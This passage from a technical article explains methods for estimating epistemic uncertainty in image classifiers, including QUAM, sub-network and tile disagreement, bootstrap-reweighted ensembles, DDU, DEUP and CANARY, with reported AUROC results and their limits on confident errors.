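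QUAM's main computational burden is a new search for every input, with up to 1,000 classes to try on ImageNet. Schweighofer and colleagues reduced it by searching only the most probable classes, and QUAM still beat dropout at equal computation on the two unusual sets. They also report that training one more ensemble member takes more computation than running the full search on both sets. But these searches changed only the last layer. If the earlier layers give the tram the same features as a typical bus, any last layer that calls it a tram will also misclassify buses, so its training loss will be too high for the search to accept it.

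The choice of γ matters too. For almost any prediction, a very flexible network may have some setting of its weights that contradicts it while still fitting the training data. A limit that is too loose would then raise the uncertainty of correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

### Recovering disagreement inside a wide network

Kirsch suspects that wide networks average away their internal disagreement. If so, it may be possible to recover some of it without training more networks, and he tried two ways to do this.

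Kirsch learned ten masks for a wide network trained on MNIST. Each mask keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix and removes the rest. He optimized the masks to be as different as possible while keeping each sub-network's loss low. Mutual information across the ten sub-networks came close to that of a real ensemble of equally wide networks. The gain in detection was less clear, and when Kirsch used total uncertainty to detect pictures of clothing, the extracted ensemble did worse than the single wide network it came from.

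The other way needs no extra training. Many image networks compute features for each tile of a grid over the image and average them before the final layer. Kirsch removed the averaging to get a separate prediction for each tile, and treated these predictions as samples, with up to 49 for the convolutional networks and up to 256 for a Transformer-based one. He then used the mutual information between tiles to decide which predictions to reject on a fresh ImageNet test set. For the convolutional networks, the remaining predictions were more accurate than when he used the entropy of the original network.

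Rescaling the logits removed much of that advantage. The original network's entropy then did better over most of the range, and the tiles helped mainly among the most certain predictions. This is encouraging because undetected errors lie there, but Kirsch calls the results mixed. For the Transformer-based network, he had to weight the tiles by their logits to get good results, and the best number of tiles varied between networks.

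Tiles can also disagree just because a dog fills only half of the photograph. Sub-networks from one training run share everything learned in that run, so if the whole network has learned to classify modern trams as buses, there is no reason to expect its sub-networks to classify them correctly.

### Adding the variation that comes from the data

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure how much epistemic uncertainty an ordinary deep ensemble misses because its members all learn from the same examples. They train several networks, giving each training example a new random weight for each network. This is a form of the bootstrap, a standard statistical method for imitating new datasets. The usual version draws examples with replacement and leaves out about 37% of them each time. Jain and Bates expect random weights to suit neural networks better because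 they keep every example.

Write D′ for a reweighted dataset, s for the random seed and p̂ for the resulting prediction. Mutual information across all the networks then splits into two parts:

$$I = \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D'}\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p]\big)-\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p])\big]}_{\text{resampling}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p])-\mathbb{E}_s[H(\hat p)]\big]}_{\text{seeds}}$$

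The resampling part is the disagreement that remains after averaging over seeds. Jain and Bates prove that, with enough data, the total matches the mutual information under the exact posterior. They then compared the parts on four tasks by fitting a line through the values for all test inputs. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, estimates how much of the total an ordinary deep ensemble captures.

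| Task | Training examples | Resampling ÷ seeds | Ordinary ensemble ÷ seeds | Share of total captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

Resampling would therefore add little on CIFAR-10 but could nearly double the estimate on the skin lesions. Large values dominate such a fit, so the slopes depend mostly on inputs with high uncertainty. They don't show that resampling raises the uncertainty of confident errors, for which both parts may be close to zero.

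Measuring the two parts separately takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, it required training 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets, or 625 in all. In practice, each ensemble member can be given its own dataset and its own seed, which takes no more computation than training an ordinary ensemble. A shortcut that estimates the effect of reweighting from a single trained network did not work as well. On MNIST, its values were about a tenth of dropout's, and Jain and Bates suspect this is because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

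The proof assumes that some setting of the weights describes the data exactly, and this assumption fails when every network shares a bias. Reweighting the tram photographs in the original collection does not add the modern trams missing from it.

### Distance from the training data

When all the samples share a mistake, one option is to stop asking whether they agree and ask whether the input resembles anything in the training set. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, do this with a single network. Their method, DDU, takes the features that the network computes for each training image and fits one Gaussian per class to them. For a new image with features z, the density is

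$$q(z)=\sum_y q(z\mid y)\,q(y)$$

where q(y) is the share of training images in class y. A low density means that the image is unfamiliar, however confident the prediction. In the *probly* library, Hofman and colleagues use the negative logarithm of this density as the epistemic estimate.

The method depends on different images having different features. Training a classifier doesn't specifically encourage this, so the classifier may give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues counter it with residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Together these encourage distances between features to roughly reflect distances between images.

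DDU separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.972 for mutual information from an ensemble of five networks and 0.944 for the entropy of an ordinary network. On ImageNet-O, DDU scored 0.632 using a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, against 0.580 for an ensemble of three. With an older type of network that had neither feature, DDU scored 0.517 and the ensemble 0.566. DDU needs far less computation than an ensemble because fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training data and each prediction takes a single run of the network.

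These results concern unfamiliar images, but many errors occur on familiar ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested a related method that gives every class the same covariance, and it was worse than plain confidence at separating errors from correct predictions. Its AUROC was 0.423 with a vision Transformer and 0.807 with a convolutional network, while plain confidence reached about 0.853 with both. These were standard pretrained networks without DDU's spectral normalisation, so this isn't a direct test of DDU. But even perfect features would not help if an image lies in the middle of the wrong class.

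### Predicting the loss from past mistakes

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, address shared errors by training a separate model on the main network's mistakes.

1. Run the trained network on validation examples that it did not learn from, and record its loss on each.
2. Train an error predictor e(x) to estimate that loss from the input, or from features of it.
3. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the aleatoric uncertainty:

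$$u(x)=e(x)-a(x)$$

The result estimates regret directly. Suppose the network gives its answer a probability of 0.98 on a group of similar validation images, and one in ten of those answers is wrong. The average loss in the group is 0.41 nats, so a good error predictor would predict a loss of about 0.4 nats for a new image of this kind, even if mutual information is 0.001. If there is no estimate of the aleatoric part, Lahlou and colleagues suggest setting it to zero, which makes the result an upper bound on regret.

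The DEUP paper illustrates the idea with a Gaussian process fitted to a curve with a gap in the data. The process underestimated its uncertainty in the gap, and after five more training points it reported almost none anywhere. An error predictor that learned how the reported variance related to actual errors gave more sensible values. When the network kept acquiring new examples, a good error predictor needed the input and also features such as the density of the training data and the variance between models, so DEUP can build on the other methods instead of replacing them.

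DEUP adds little computation, but it needs labelled examples that the main network has not used, and confident errors are rare among them. A validation set of 10,000 images might contain 150 confident errors, spread over many unrelated kinds of mistake. The error predictor can learn that the network confuses modern trams with buses only if the validation set includes modern trams. If annotators labelled coyotes as wolves and the network does the same, the error predictor cannot learn to flag the mistake, because the recorded loss on those images is low.

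### Combining confidence with unusual features

The most recent of these methods, CANARY, combines ordinary confidence with the part of the features that confidence does not reflect. Shin and Kim point out that their main network's confidence is a single number computed from 768 features. For any image, small changes to the features in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave that number almost unchanged.

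Most distance scores add little to confidence, they found, because both measure how clearly an image belongs to one class. For example, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training images raised the AUROC of distance alone by 5.6 percentage points, but by only about 0.2 once they had combined it with confidence. CANARY therefore discards the main directions of variation first:

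1. Take the features of all correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove them.
2. For a new image, use what remains of the features to measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther away, and the confidence into s_m, the share that have lower confidence.
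4. Combine the two, with a weight w chosen on validation data:

$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

A low S is a warning. The method requires no retraining or unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, the stored features take up about 0.6 GB, and each prediction takes about 50 microseconds longer on a consumer graphics card.

Shin and Kim tested how well CANARY separates errors from correct predictions on 77 altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. The table gives mean AUROCs for three of their five main networks.

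| Network | Plain confidence | CANARY | Weight w on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.70 |

The gains are small but consistent. Across all five networks, CANARY was at least as good as confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons on a measure based on the risk–coverage curve, and in 379 by AUROC, with a largest AUROC loss of 0.0002. The counts overstate this consistency, because 375 of the comparisons use the same images with different kinds of artificial damage. Gains were generally larger on natural changes. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the usual classes, the AUROC for the Swin-B network rose from 0.820 to 0.839.

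CANARY helps most when a model's confidence is poor at distinguishing errors from correct predictions. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning, the one whose confidence ranked errors less well gained 0.42 percentage points, while the other gained 0.08. A practitioner can therefore estimate the benefit from ordinary validation data before installing CANARY.

The weight also limits what CANARY can do about a very confident error. A misclassified image might have higher confidence than 90% of correct validation images but a distance that only 1% of them exceed. With w = 0.95, it gets the same score as an image at a typical distance whose confidence is higher than 73% of them, so most thresholds would still accept it. With w = 0.70, that figure falls to 17%, and a user who rejects the least certain fifth of predictions would catch the error. Shin and Kim's averages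 cover errors at every level of confidence, so they don't show how often this happens.

The CANARY paper acknowledges that its method cannot detect an error on an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. If the network gives the modern tram the features of an ordinary bus, the image's distance will be short and its density under DDU will be high. DEUP could flag the error only if the validation set contained similar trams. Otherwise, the repair has to change what the network learns, by adding photographs of modern trams, correcting labels or using sharper input images.
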